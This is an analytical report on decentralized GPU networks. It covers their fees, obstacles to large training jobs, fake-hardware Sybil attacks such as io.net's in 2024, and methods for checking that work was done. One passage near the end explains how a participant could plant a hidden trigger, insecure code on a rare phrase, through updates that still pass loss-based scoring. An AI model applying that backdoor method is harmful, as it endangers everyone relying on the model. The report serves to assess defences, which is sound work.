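Livepeer began as a network for converting video between formats. Its *Real-time AI Video Drives Q1 ATHs* reports customer fees of $257,300 for the first quarter of 2026, an all-time high and within 2% of Akash's lease revenue. AI inference was the largest source of fees. The network processed 134 million minutes of video, at about a fifth of a cent a minute. Video volume grew twice as fast as fees, so Livepeer too was earning less for each unit of work. Akash had lost nearly half its revenue, and both networks were now earning about $1 million a year.

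Render's main business is still rendering 3D frames. In April 2025 its token holders voted 2.9 million to 7,100 to add a second network for general computing and AI. When Render Network (2025) announced the result, it had not yet set up the first group of GPU suppliers and was inviting potential customers to test their ideas. Render's years of experience with artists are therefore weak evidence of its capacity for AI work. Earlier that year Akash claimed to earn three times as much as Render, but Akash is a rival, so its claim deserves some caution.

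io.net advertises on another scale. In early 2026 it claimed more than 300,000 verified GPUs, about 900 times Akash's average for the quarter, but its earlier counts were inflated and its utilisation is hard to establish. An advertised total may include machines that are switched off, rented out elsewhere or too old for anyone to want. Akash shows how far apart the measures can be even when the hardware exists. Its programme had signed up more than 1,100 GPUs by early 2026, but on an average day that quarter the network had 334 and customers used 84.

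Customers spent very little on Akash even though GPUs were scarce and buyers in the ordinary market were committing billions of dollars in advance. In August 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs in large data centres, had sold out its capacity, more than doubled its revenue and reached a backlog of $104 billion in signed contracts that it had yet to fulfil. That backlog is about 20,000 times everything that customers had spent on Akash by March 2026.

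Akash claims that inference on its network costs 70–85% less than on Amazon's equivalent service, so price cannot be the main reason. Large buyers evidently want something besides a low hourly price.

### Why large training jobs are rare

Training a large model on many machines requires a fast connection between them. Suppose each machine has to send its changes to a model of 10 billion parameters, which at two bytes per parameter is 20 gigabytes. InfiniBand, the cabling that many AI data centres use to connect their servers, can carry 400 gigabits a second and would send this in 0.4 seconds. An internet connection of one gigabit a second, which is faster than most homes have, would take 160 seconds. Machines that had to do this over the internet after every batch would spend most of their time waiting.

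Akash Network's *Core Engineering* (2026) reports that until the spring of 2026 the network could not use InfiniBand links between servers, even where a provider had them, and so could not host jobs that needed them. Overclock added support between April and June, in 78 hours of work that cost about $12,900. Providers still have to own the cables and switches, which evidently cost more than the software. InfiniBand also works only within a building, so it helps a customer who rents many servers from one provider but does not connect servers that belong to different providers.

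The servers also need to be alike. When machines update a model together, each round takes as long as the slowest machine needs. An A100 does about a third as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so if both get equal shares of the work, the H100s sit idle about two-thirds of the time. Software can assign unequal shares, but that makes the job harder to run. The 120 GPUs in proposal 315 were of three kinds. The largest matching set was 64 H200s, enough to fill eight servers, and the proposal doesn't require them to be in one place. Other customers were also using most of the subsidised GPUs most of the time. This may partly explain why the SemiAnalysis reviewers couldn't get even the one H200 they wanted.

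The more machines a job uses, the more likely it is that at least one will fail. Suppose each rented machine has a 99% chance of staying up for a week. The chance that 100 machines all stay up is then 0.99^100, or 37%, and for 1,000 machines it is about 1 in 23,000. A training run can restart from its last saved copy, but each failure delays every machine in the job. MEXC's *AKT After the AI Rally* (2026) judges that Akash is well suited to inference and batches of independent jobs, but that large training jobs need much more careful management.

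Akash has been trying to win larger customers. Javed describes plans to give them direct access to the hardware, which would remove a layer of software that reduces its performance by 10–15%. Overclock already sells reserved capacity through its own sales channel. It charges a 30% fee on those sales, a third of it for the risk of guaranteeing service and another third for finding the customers. In November 2026 the company announced forward contracts, which let customers secure GPUs for a later date (Overclock Labs' *Akash Unveils Akash Forwards, Bringing Commodity-Style Forward Trading to AI Compute* (2026)).

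These changes make Akash more useful for training and also more like an ordinary cloud. An auction among anonymous addresses can fill an order for one GPU, but an order for a few hundred identical GPUs requires someone to find them, reserve them for months and take responsibility when they fail. Aethir's side of the market has moved in the same direction. In 2026 Axe Compute, a company that holds Aethir's token, signed contracts to supply customers with dedicated clusters that it owns itself. A regulator who wanted to know what was running on one of these clusters could ask Axe Compute and read the contract.

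## Fake hardware and how networks check that a machine is real

A provider on Akash earns nothing from the market until a customer leases its machine, and a customer who leased a GPU that didn't exist would soon notice. Fake hardware is harder to detect on networks that pay providers for being available. Before customers arrive, hardly anyone tries to use the machines, and the main evidence that a GPU exists is a report from the computer that is supposed to contain it. A short program can produce the same report without a GPU. Posing as many machines or participants to collect rewards is called a Sybil attack.

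### What a fake machine earns

The temptation comes down to one line of arithmetic:

expected profit per fake = (1 − p) × R − p × D − c

R is the reward for a machine still listed when the network pays out, p is the chance that the network catches the fake before then, D is the deposit the cheat loses if caught, and c is the cost of creating the fake.

Suppose the reward is $50, a fake costs 10 cents and the network takes no deposit. Even if the network catches 99% of fakes, each one still makes an average profit of 40 cents, so 10,000 of them make $4,000. Cheating loses money only if the network catches more than 99.8% of fakes. An honest provider has to buy a GPU and keep it powered to earn the same $50.

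Some networks still pay for idle machines. Lium, a Bittensor subnet that rents out GPUs, sets aside 7.5% of the new tokens meant for providers for machines that customers are renting. According to Lium's *Idle pay and rented extra*, up to 92.5% can go to idle machines, and the network burns whatever they don't receive. To be paid, idle machines must pass the validators' checks, have enough memory and disk space, and charge no more than a set price. Lium also caps how many idle GPUs of each kind it pays in full. If the cap is 64 and 128 are idle, each earns half the rate. Under such a cap, a large number of fake GPUs would mostly take money from honest providers.

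When a marketplace pays bonuses for rented machines, a provider can also cheat by renting its own machine from a second account. The provider gets the fee back, minus the marketplace's cut, and collects the bonus.

### io.net in April 2024

In spring 2024, io.net was preparing to launch its token, and people who connected GPUs expected a share. The company was due to record what each of them had earned on 25 April. A week earlier, according to ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024), it warned that it would exclude virtual GPUs, meaning software posing as hardware.

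Around the time of that warning, about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect, according to chief executive Ahmad Shadid in The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. Some people were selling virtual GPUs to others who wanted the rewards. Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that attackers also used leaked user IDs to make fake machines appear on io.net's public explorer, the website that displays the network's hardware.

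io.net brought in new security measures, and the number of active connections it displayed fell from about 600,000 to about 10,000. Not all of the missing machines were fake. Providers had to restart and update their software, and ABMedia explains that genuine machines also dropped out of the count until their owners did so.

Critics had been questioning the numbers for days. The most prominent, former drug-company executive Martin Shkreli, pointed to conflicting GPU counts on io.net, and others also had trouble verifying them. io.net's chief strategy officer, known as Hushky, admitted that the company had made mistakes but hinted that Shkreli had ulterior motives, calling io.net "collateral damage in a personal situation". The company said it was the victim of an attack, but it had been showing the inflated count to customers and future token buyers, a month after raising $30 million at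 a $1 billion valuation.

Hushky also said the network was serving "tens of thousands of compute hours per month". The clean-up left about 12,000 GPUs that io.net considered real, which could supply 8.6 million GPU-hours a month. Even 100,000 hours would have been little more than 1% of that, so very few customers could have discovered a fake.

The size of the rewards helps explain the attack. Søndergaard (2025), in *IO.net*, an analysis for the research firm Nansen, puts the initial giveaway at 32.5 million tokens. An equal split among 600,000 listings would give each about 54 tokens. At the $1 billion valuation and the maximum supply of 800 million tokens, each token would be worth $1.25 and each listing about $68. The real split was not equal, and some of the tokens went to a separate campaign, but even a fraction of $68 is a large reward for submitting a line of false data.

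Shadid resigned in June 2024, two days before the token launched. Own Your Mind's *io.net*, a critical review of the network, says he left amid questions about the GPU figures and allegations about his earlier crypto projects.

### What io.net can show now

io.net's published counts have covered very different things:

| Date | GPUs | What the count covered |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024, before the clean-up | over 500,000 | machines shown on the network |
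| April 2024, after a first round of tests | 120,000 | "verified" machines, many of which also proved fake |
| April 2024, final count | about 12,000 | real, active and able to join a cluster |
| March 2025 | 327,000 | verified |
| March 2025 | 5,350 | cluster-ready |

The last two rows describe the same network in the same month. Cluster-ready machines, which have passed the current checks and are ready for a customer, made up 1.6% of the verified total. Søndergaard measures the network's growth from 60,000 verified GPUs in March 2024, but that was before the clean-up left only 12,000. Own Your Mind, from about March 2026, reports that roughly 6,720 pass verification on a given day. Yellow cites company materials that claim tens of thousands of cluster-ready GPUs and warns investors that nobody has audited them.

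io.net does appear to have paying customers. It reported 7.1 million compute hours for January 2025 and average earnings of more than $64,000 a day, which comes to about 28 cents an hour. An H100 rents for around $2 an hour, so most of those hours were probably on much cheaper hardware. The hours are also hard to square with the hardware count. They would keep more than 9,500 GPUs busy all month, but io.net had only 5,350 cluster-ready GPUs in March. The total may include ordinary processors, or GPUs that the cluster-ready count leaves out.

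In 2026 io.net published a plan to change how it pays providers. The paper, *The Incentive Dynamic Engine (IDE)*, concedes that the old schedule of fixed rewards had "disconnected token emission from real network activity". Under the new plan, the total payout each hour is:

hourly payout = active GPUs × (target return + operating cost)

The payout still grows with the number of active GPUs, whether or not customers are using them. A fake GPU uses no electricity, so its owner would keep the allowance for operating costs as well as the return. The new formula therefore depends on an accurate count as much as the old one did.

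### Timed tests

io.net now tests every machine once an hour. Its guide, *What is Proof-of-Work?*, describes a puzzle like the ones that Bitcoin miners solve. The machine tries one number after another until a scrambling function turns one of them into a result with, say, enough zeros at the start. Finding such a number takes a lot of computation, but checking it takes almost none. The puzzle can keep a machine busy for up to 15 minutes in every hour.

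Because the search is random, a genuine machine can fail a test by bad luck. Suppose the deadline is five times the claimed chip's average search time. The chip will miss it with probability e^−5, or 0.7%, so with 24 tests a day it has a 15% chance of failing at least one. io.net tells providers that a correctly configured machine will occasionally time out. A chip half as fast will still pass 92% of the time, so one pass is weak evidence of a machine's speed, but the average time over 100 tests would easily separate the two chips.

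In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) examine tests that fit AI chips more closely. One has the GPU multiply large matrices, which is most of the work in a language model. The amount of arithmetic is fixed, so the time it takes is much more predictable than for a puzzle, and the test would expose an A100 passed off as an H100. Another test consists of steps that the GPU can only do in order. Adding chips doesn't speed it up, so it shows that a machine kept working without a break.

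A third test checks that the data is in the GPU's own memory, which is much faster to read than memory elsewhere in the computer. Speed alone isn't enough to distinguish an H200 from an H100, so without a memory check a provider could list an H100 as the more expensive H200. io.net checks memory for the same reason. Monfared and colleagues describe their tests as indicators of what a GPU is doing but don't call them proof.

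All these tests show that a chip of roughly the right speed answered at a particular moment, but it may not have been the chip in the listing. If a network tested machines one after another for 15 minutes each, one real GPU could take the test for four listings. Gonka, a network that pays GPU owners to run AI models, deals with this by testing everyone at once. A GPU that has to answer for four listings at the same moment can do only a quarter of the work for each.

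A provider could still rent the machine to someone else between tests, so Gonka adds tests at random times and records how often each provider misses or botches its assigned work. Gonka's *Announcements* (2026) says that these records "may not reveal every gap between claimed and available capacity", especially when there are few customers. Since October 2026, an approved challenger has been able to make one provider run the test at full capacity until the next regular round. The challenger puts up a payment, which goes to the provider if it passes. If the provider fails, it pays a penalty and the challenger gets the payment back.

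The same upgrade fixed a more serious flaw. Until then, a provider that claimed more hardware immediately gained more votes and influence over the checks on other providers, so it could use unproven machines to help decide which machines were real. That influence now depends on the capacity the provider proved in the previous round, though new machines still earn rewards at once.

### Fingerprints, signatures and deposits

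Tiny differences in timing can also help identify a particular chip. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how long each processing block on a rented GPU took to reach different parts of its memory. On an RTX 5090 that ran at full load for six hours, the typical measurement varied by only 0.09 clock cycles, out of about 350. The pattern also distinguished this card from an RTX PRO 6000 every time. Those are different models, however, and Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for telling apart two cards of the same model.

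Their method can also show roughly where a chip is. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, so a reply that arrives within 0.79 milliseconds must come from a machine no more than 79 km away. Using 168 measuring points around the world, Alpay and Alpay placed a rented B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The operator can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so the method can show that a chip is near a place but not that it is far from one. A regulator could use this to check that an exported chip is still in an approved country, if the operator agrees to run the test.

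Some of Nvidia's data-centre chips can provide stronger evidence that they are real. Each has a secret key built in at the factory, which it can use to sign a statement about its model and software. Consumer cards lack this feature, and Monfared and colleagues cite researchers who have broken Nvidia's protections at low cost. Even a valid signature doesn't show that the chip is idle or that the provider owns it. Requiring a signature would also give Nvidia, a company that governments can regulate, a say in which machines may join a network meant to be open to anyone.

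Deposits make it expensive to be caught with fake hardware, though they don't help identify it. io.net requires a deposit of at least 200 of its tokens per chip, which is worth $22.80 at the 11.4-cent price given in Own Your Mind. If the network in the earlier example confiscated this amount from each fake it caught, cheating would stop being profitable once it caught 69% of fakes, instead of 99.8%. At the token's record price of $6.43, the same deposit would be worth $1,286, and catching 4% would be enough. io.net's new plan sets rewards in dollars, so a fall in the token's price reduces the value of the deposit but not the reward for cheating.

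On io.net, the company runs the checks itself, using its own servers and software that outsiders can't inspect, and it can block any machine. This control makes fakes easier to remove, but it also gives the company the power to stop the network. io.net therefore does well on the second link in the strong claim, catching fakes, only because it fails the fifth, that no one can be made to stop the network.

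### Real machines that are not available

A GPU can pass all of these tests and still add nothing to the world's supply. The marketplace GPU.net advertised 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers. In *GPU.net*, another of their SemiAnalysis reviews, Nanos, Nishball and Patel report booking errors when they tried to rent the main data-centre versions of the H100 and H200. They did get two other machines, which were in data centres belonging to the cloud companies Hyperstack and Sharon AI. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* also lists Hyperstack as a provider in its own right. Reselling isn't dishonest, but anyone who added up the capacity of every provider and marketplace would count some machines twice.

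Other machines are busy earning tokens elsewhere. Pearl is a blockchain whose promoters say its miners do useful AI work. Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, estimates that it has the computing power of about 320,000 GPUs and draws 112 megawatts, but finds that it does no useful AI computation. Its miners multiply random matrices instead. Both figures are estimates rather than counts of machines, and the power figure is probably just the estimated number of GPUs multiplied by the rating of a typical card, since it comes to exactly 350 watts per GPU.

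Some of Pearl's miners evidently rent their GPUs. Tom's Hardware connects the mining to higher prices for budget GPUs on Vast.ai, an ordinary rental marketplace, where utilisation rose from 57% to 94% after the mining software came out in May 2026. This is better evidence than anything on Akash for the first link, drawing in enough hardware, because it suggests that token rewards can attract real GPUs on a large scale within months. But the GPUs were consumer-class cards, and they went wherever the rewards were highest. A training run would have to keep outbidding Pearl for them until it finished.

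io.net has had to guard against the same problem. Since November 2024 it has required listed machines to stay idle until a customer hires them, and its guide *Device Utilization Threshold* warns that it may block machines that break the rule and cut their rewards.

How quickly io.net's network could pass California's regulatory threshold of 1e26 operations depends on which GPUs are counted. If all 327,000 verified GPUs were H100s and could work together, they would take about nine days. The 5,350 cluster-ready GPUs would take almost a year and a half if they were also H100s, but at a price of 28 cents an hour, few of them can have been.

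## How a network checks that work was done correctly

A provider with a genuine H100 can still cheat by answering a customer's questions with a smaller model than it advertises, skipping part of the training data, or making up results. A network that pays for results therefore has to check the results as well as the machines.

### Repeating the work

The simplest check is to do the job again on another machine and compare the answers. Doing this for every job would at least double the cost, so a network would normally audit a random sample and confiscate the deposit of any provider that fails. If p is the chance of an audit, g is what the provider saves by cheating and S is its deposit, cheating does not pay when:

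p × S > (1 − p) × g

If a provider saves $10 by faking a job and the network audits 1% of jobs, then in 100 jobs the provider can expect to keep the $10 ninety-nine times and lose its deposit once. The deposit therefore has to be above $990 to deter cheating. io.net's minimum deposit per chip was worth $22.80 in early 2026, which would deter the same cheat only if the network audited more than 30% of jobs. The deposit is also the only deterrent, because a provider that loses it can come back under a new address.

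Comparing two machines' answers can miss cheating, because one person may own both machines and make them return the same wrong answer. Two machines that both do the work properly also often return different answers, so a mismatch doesn't prove that either one cheated.

### Why honest machines disagree

Computers round results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors, and different chips split it differently, so an A100 and a 4090 can get slightly different results from the same program and data. Training feeds each result into the next step, so these differences carry forward. Networks tend to compare hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file, but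 a single changed digit produces a completely different hash, so two machines' hashes can differ even when both did the work correctly.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) addresses both the disagreements and the computing power needed to settle them. Its method, developed largely at Gensyn, gives the same job to two or more providers and guarantees the right result if at least one is honest. A referee with little computing power settles any dispute.

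Suppose two providers each train a model for 8,000 steps and report different final hashes. Each has saved a copy of the model every 400 steps and sends the referee the hashes of those 20 copies. The referee finds the first pair that differ, say at step 2,800, so the providers diverged between steps 2,400 and 2,800. They rerun those 400 steps and report a hash every 20 steps. They then rerun the 20 steps in which the hashes first differ and report a hash after every step, which leaves a single disputed step.

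That step still involves too much work for the referee, so the providers break it down into operations, such as one matrix multiplication, and hash the input and output of each. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree. If they disagree about which operation comes next, the referee checks the customer's specification. If they disagree about the input, it checks the input against a hash that both had already accepted. If they agree on the input but disagree on the output, the referee recomputes that one operation. The providers have rerun 421 of 8,000 steps, or about 5%. They also need to store copies of the model, and 20 copies of a model with 8 billion parameters take about 640 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter.

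This depends on honest machines getting identical results. RepOps, a library that forms the second part of the work, makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order, which leaves some of their processors idle. With RepOps, training a model with about 1 billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100 and nearly five times as long on a T4, an older and smaller chip. If two A100s each do the whole job, the customer pays for about 3.3 times as much computing as one ordinary run would need. RepOps also works only with 32-bit numbers, while developers usually train large models with 16-bit numbers because AI chips process them much faster. The 67% figure doesn't include that slowdown, because the ordinary runs in the comparison also used 32-bit numbers.

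At the time of publication, RepOps could match results only between single GPUs, but any large training run uses many. Making results reproducible takes less overhead in a data centre full of identical chips. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports an overhead of 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. Mixed hardware is part of a marketplace's appeal, but it adds a lot of overhead to checking work by repeating it.

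### Replay with a margin for error

The alternative is to accept answers that are close enough. Proof-of-learning, which Jia and others proposed in 2021, was an early attempt. The trainer saves copies of the model during training, and a checker reruns the parts of training in which the parameters changed most. If the rerun ends near the saved copy, the work passes. Arun and colleagues object that such methods have no rigorous guarantee. They cite *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, a 2023 paper that demonstrated attacks. Its eight authors include all seven who proposed proof-of-learning.

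The margin allowed for honest rounding differences also leaves room for cheating. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to narrow that margin by comparing gradients, the changes to each parameter calculated from the training data. They compare gradients because later steps in the update can shrink the signs of tampering before they reach the parameters themselves. They ran the same training on ten kinds of GPU to measure how much results differ without cheating, and set the allowed difference at three times what they saw.

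The customer first publishes the starting model, the data and its order, and every random choice that affects the result. The provider trains the model, saves its state at intervals and posts a hash of those states on a blockchain. A public random number, drawn only after the hash is posted, determines which intervals to check, so the provider cannot do only those intervals correctly. A committee reruns them and compares gradients.

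In tests, this method caught dropped data, out-of-date updates, less compute-intensive arithmetic and altered data. Su and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the limit and kept every change below it. The attack could alter a model's answers in chosen cases while leaving its benchmark scores nearly unchanged. It evaded proof-of-learning even when a checker could compare every step, but never evaded the new method with intervals of 2,000 steps. Checking added 14.3% to the computation. However, the tests used fine-tuning jobs, and the largest language model had 4 billion parameters. The method also requires most of the committee to be honest and does not cover tampering with the optimiser's stored state, the running averages that many training programs use to calculate the next update.

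A tolerance brings false alarms with it, so the deposit has to be larger. Su and colleagues give a fuller version of the deterrence condition:

(d − f) × (payment + deposit) > saving + (1 − d) × V

Here d is the chance of catching a cheat, f is the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest provider's job, and V is anything else the cheat gains if the bad work goes through. Assume again that cheating saves $10 and that the network catches 1% of cheats. If f and V are both zero, the payment and deposit together must exceed $1,000. If the network also rejects one honest job in 200, the total must exceed $2,000, and honest providers lose an average of $10 a job to wrongful rejections.

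A saboteur differs from a lazy provider in V, the amount the provider gains by cheating. If planting a hidden behaviour in the model is worth $1 million to the provider, the same network would need a deposit of about $198 million to deter it. If the network caught 99% of cheats, a deposit of about $10,000 would be enough. Occasional audits can therefore deter providers who want to save on electricity, but a network that needs to prevent sabotage has to check nearly everything.

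### Fingerprints of inference

Inference is easier to check than training because a checker can repeat it much faster than the provider did it. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. A checker already has the finished answer and can run the whole text through the model at once.

Prime Intellect's method, TOPLOC, takes advantage of this. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. The provider sends a compact fingerprint of some of them along with the answer. The checker runs the text through its own copy of the model and compares the activations with the fingerprint, allowing for small rounding differences. A different model, or a cruder version of the same one, produces different activations. According to *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a training run that used this method,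 an audit can be up to 100 times faster than generating the answer. At that speed, auditing every answer adds about 1% to the cost, and auditing a random tenth adds 0.1%. A network that can audit this often doesn't need large deposits. If it checks half of all answers, a deposit of just over $10 is enough to deter the $10 cheat.

The fingerprint doesn't show that the large model wrote the text. A provider could write the answer with a small, cheap model, then run the large one once over the finished text to obtain a genuine fingerprint. INTELLECT-2's checkers therefore also tested whether the large model could plausibly have generated the text, and checked the data for other irregularities.

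TOPLOC provides statistical evidence, and the checker needs the model and enough hardware to run it. TOPLOC also covers only inference. INTELLECT-2 could use it because outsiders generated answers for the model to learn from but did not calculate the updates to the model. A network that has outsiders calculate the updates needs another way to check their work.

### Cryptographic proofs

With a cryptographic proof, the checker doesn't have to rerun the work or allow a margin for error. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. It then writes the model's calculations as equations in whole numbers and produces a proof that they all hold. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less, and if it is a zero-knowledge proof, the checker learns nothing about the parameters.

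Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a long sum, and a technique called sumcheck makes such sums quick to verify. In each round, the checker sends a random number, which the prover uses to reduce the claim to one about a sum half as long. After 30 rounds, a sum of a billion terms has shrunk to a single term, and the checker will almost certainly detect a false starting total. The checker does little work, but the prover has to process every term and commit to every intermediate number in the calculation.

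Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured what this costs for models with 7 billion parameters on A100s:

| Task | Text tokens | Time to prove | Compared with doing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, one layer | 1,024 | 33.6 seconds | 341 times |
| Inference, one layer | 2,048 | 47.8 seconds | 249 times |
| One fine-tuning step | 64 | 38 seconds | 5,000 times |
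| One fine-tuning step | 2,048 | 253 seconds | 11,100 times |

The model has 32 layers, so proving that it processed one text of 2,048 tokens would take about 25 minutes. The fine-tuning left the original parameters unchanged and trained a small add-on. Pre-training changes every parameter, so it would probably be harder to prove. INTELLECT-1's training would have taken a single H100 nearly five years. Even if proving took 11,100 times as long as training, proving that run would take more than 50,000 H100-years.

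The computation needed to prove inference is falling faster. The start-up Attestable reports proving 53 text tokens a second from a model with 31 billion parameters on one H100. It achieves this partly by running the model's matrix multiplications in whole-number arithmetic, which is easier to prove. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the company had not said by 12 August 2026 which proof system it used, so outsiders could not judge how hard its proofs would be to forge. At 53 tokens a second, proving AkashML's traffic in March would occupy about 370 H100s, more than the total number of GPUs offered on Akash on an average day that quarter.

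*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that gives up some certainty for speed. The provider commits to all the intermediate numbers but reveals only those along a path through the model, together with the parameters that connect them. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with an earlier system, zkLLM. The guarantee depends on different models leaving distinguishable traces, so it is closer in strength to a fingerprint than to a full proof.

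Another way to reduce the work of checking is to prove something about the finished model rather than its training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how well a saved model performs on test text chosen by an auditor. The proof takes from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, however long the training lasted. It would expose a trainer who delivered a model worse than promised, but not one who used forbidden data or added a hidden behaviour that the test text did not trigger.

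A provider can produce a valid proof while doing much less work than it claims. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong and Liu, 2026) describes a provider that declares a large model but fills it with parameters that make most of the arithmetic unnecessary, so it does only the work of a much smaller model. In the simplest example, a matrix is full of zeros, so the equations hold without anyone doing the multiplication. A customer is safe if the commitment matches a known model, but a network that paid by declared size would be overcharged.

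Another problem, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out, is that existing systems prove a whole-number version of the calculation, while GPUs normally train models with rounded fractions. They propose a design that would prove random samples of the real arithmetic and slow training by only 2–10%. They estimate that a working prototype would take about three years. The design relies on an auditor's device monitoring the traffic inside one cluster, so it would not easily transfer to scattered machines owned by strangers.

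### Hardware that signs what it ran

Protected hardware replaces most of the mathematics with trust in a chip maker. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an area of encrypted memory that even the machine's owner cannot read. The processor can also sign a statement about the software it has loaded, using its factory key. In a step called attestation, the customer checks that statement against the expected values. This confirms that the right program started on a genuine chip, and no one has to repeat the work.

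Akash introduced confidential computing in late July 2026. A customer adds one line to the deployment file, and only providers that offer the feature can bid. The program then runs in its own small virtual machine, with encrypted memory and an encrypted connection between the CPU and the GPU. In *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash*, Osuri tells customers that requesting an enclave does not prove they got one, and that the example published at launch performed no attestation. Akash was still developing tools to include attestation in ordinary deployments.

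*Confidential Computing* (Murty, 2025), Akash's plan for the feature, included an easy-to-use interface for attestation and gave an estimated completion date of 31 July 2026. Akash Network's technical specification, *Confidential Compute via Kata Containers*, also covers attestation. The launch therefore delivered the protected environment before the easy-to-use interface for checking it. Customers who knew how could collect and check the signed statements themselves, but the rest still had to trust the provider, as on any other lease.

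This mode slows some jobs more than others. On H100-generation chips, it limits data transfer between the processor and GPU to about 4 gigabytes a second, so loading a 10-billion-parameter model takes about 5 seconds. That delay hardly matters for a chatbot that runs for a week. The direct links between GPUs of that generation are also unencrypted, which exposes data when a model is too large for one chip. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips fix both problems. Osuri also warned that few providers had the hardware yet and that some requests would get no bids.

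For training, Xia and colleagues describe a hybrid in which a provider trains on ordinary GPUs, commits to the numbers passing between parts of the model, and later reruns random parts in protected hardware. This adds 11–36% overhead to fine-tuning, far less than a cryptographic proof would. But as the last section noted, researchers have broken Nvidia's protections at low cost, and someone who keeps a chip at home has the most opportunity to attack it. Protected hardware therefore suits a known data centre better than an anonymous provider.

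### Scoring a contribution by its effect

Templar, a Bittensor subnet that trains language models, uses a scoring system called Gauntlet to test whether a participant's work made the model better. Gauntlet measures this by loss, the size of the model's errors when it predicts the next piece of text. It doesn't try to establish how the participant did the work.

All participants start each round with the same model. Each receives some training data and uses it to compute an update, a set of proposed changes to the model's parameters. A validator measures the model's loss on a small batch of text, applies the update to a copy of the model and measures the loss again. Updates that reduce the loss more get higher scores. The network then combines the updates from the highest-scoring participants and sends the result to everyone.

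This check takes little computation because the validator only has to run the model forwards, which takes a third of the computation of training on the same text. Suppose the validator tests each update on two samples, one of assigned text and one of other text, each 1% as long as the text the participant trained on. Running the model on both samples before and after the update takes about 4 × 1/3 × 1%, or 1.3%, of the participant's computation. Templar reduces this further by testing only some participants in each round. In the run that *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes, validators could compare five per round over 20,000 rounds. Scores from a single round were very noisy, so validators kept a running rating of each participant, as chess federations do for players. All participants also faced quicker checks, such as whether they were online and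 had the current version of the model.

Random numbers fail the test because they don't reduce the loss. Copying is harder to catch, since a copied update works as well as the original. Gauntlet therefore compares each update's effect on the text its sender was assigned with its effect on other text. An honest participant's update should help most on the text it trained on. A copier has trained on neither, so its update will help more on the other text about half the time, and the copier gets a negative score whenever that happens. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports the system's largest run so far, the pre-training of a 72-billion-parameter model.

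Gauntlet is the best evidence from these networks that a network can catch fake work, the second link in the strong claim. It has worked in real pre-training with strangers, which none of the stricter methods has done, and its overhead is low enough that a large run could use it. It has been tested less against people trying to damage the model than against people trying to get paid without doing the work.

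A harmful update can reduce the loss. A participant could train honestly and then add a small change that makes the model write insecure code whenever a rare phrase appears in the request. If the phrase occurs in one document in a million and the validator tests 1,000 documents, the chance that the test includes it is 0.1%. Even then, one bad result would hardly affect the average, and the update would earn a good score because most of it is useful. A participant could use the same method to make the model worse in one language or wrong about one company. Combining the update with other people's would dilute the change, but the participant can submit it again in every round. The attacks on fine-tuned models that Su and colleagues tested show that such narrow changes can leave overall scores almost unchanged.

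Repeating the participant's work would be more likely to expose the addition, but only if the network fixed the data and every random choice in advance. Gauntlet instead lets participants compete to find better ways to train, which is part of its appeal.

### Correct work and its purpose

All these methods test whether a provider did the job as required, but not whether the job should have been done. The same matrix multiplications can train a translation model or one that finds weaknesses in power stations, and a proof that the arithmetic is right is equally valid for both.

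The methods differ in how much they reveal to other people. Someone who repeats a training job needs the data and the model, and could recognise what the job is for. TOPLOC's checkers need the model and the text of the answers, and Gauntlet's validators need the model and samples of the data. Zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves are designed to hide such information. A provider whose GPU runs a job inside an enclave cannot tell a regulator what the job is, even if it wants to help. If networks move from repetition to proofs and enclaves, they could become better at catching cheats but harder to oversee.

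The checks don't reliably measure the amount of computation either, although the thresholds in European and Californian law depend on it. Gong and Liu's hollow model comes with a valid proof of far more arithmetic than anyone performed. Templar pays for results and does not control how much text each participant processes, so *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* gives only an estimate of 100–200 billion tokens for its 1.2-billion-parameter model. That puts the training compute between 7 × 10^20 and 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. The model is much too small for the uncertainty to matter legally, but the records of a run near a threshold could be just as imprecise.

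| Method | What it shows | Added cost | Largest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition with a referee (Verde) | The result is right, if at least one provider is honest | More than twice the original job with two A100s | Tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters |
| Replay with a tolerance (OVIG) | Sampled stretches of training match the declared procedure closely | 14.3% | Fine-tuning tests on models of up to 4 billion parameters |
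| Fingerprints (TOPLOC) | The stated model very probably processed the text | About 1% at best if every answer is checked | Training of INTELLECT-2 |
| Cryptographic proof | The result follows from the committed parameters | About 250–340 times for inference, 5,000–11,100 times for a fine-tuning step | Attestable's tests on a 31-billion-parameter model |
| Protected hardware | A genuine chip started the expected program, if the customer checks the attestation | 11–36% for fine-tuning with spot checks | Commercial rental, including on Akash since July 2026 |
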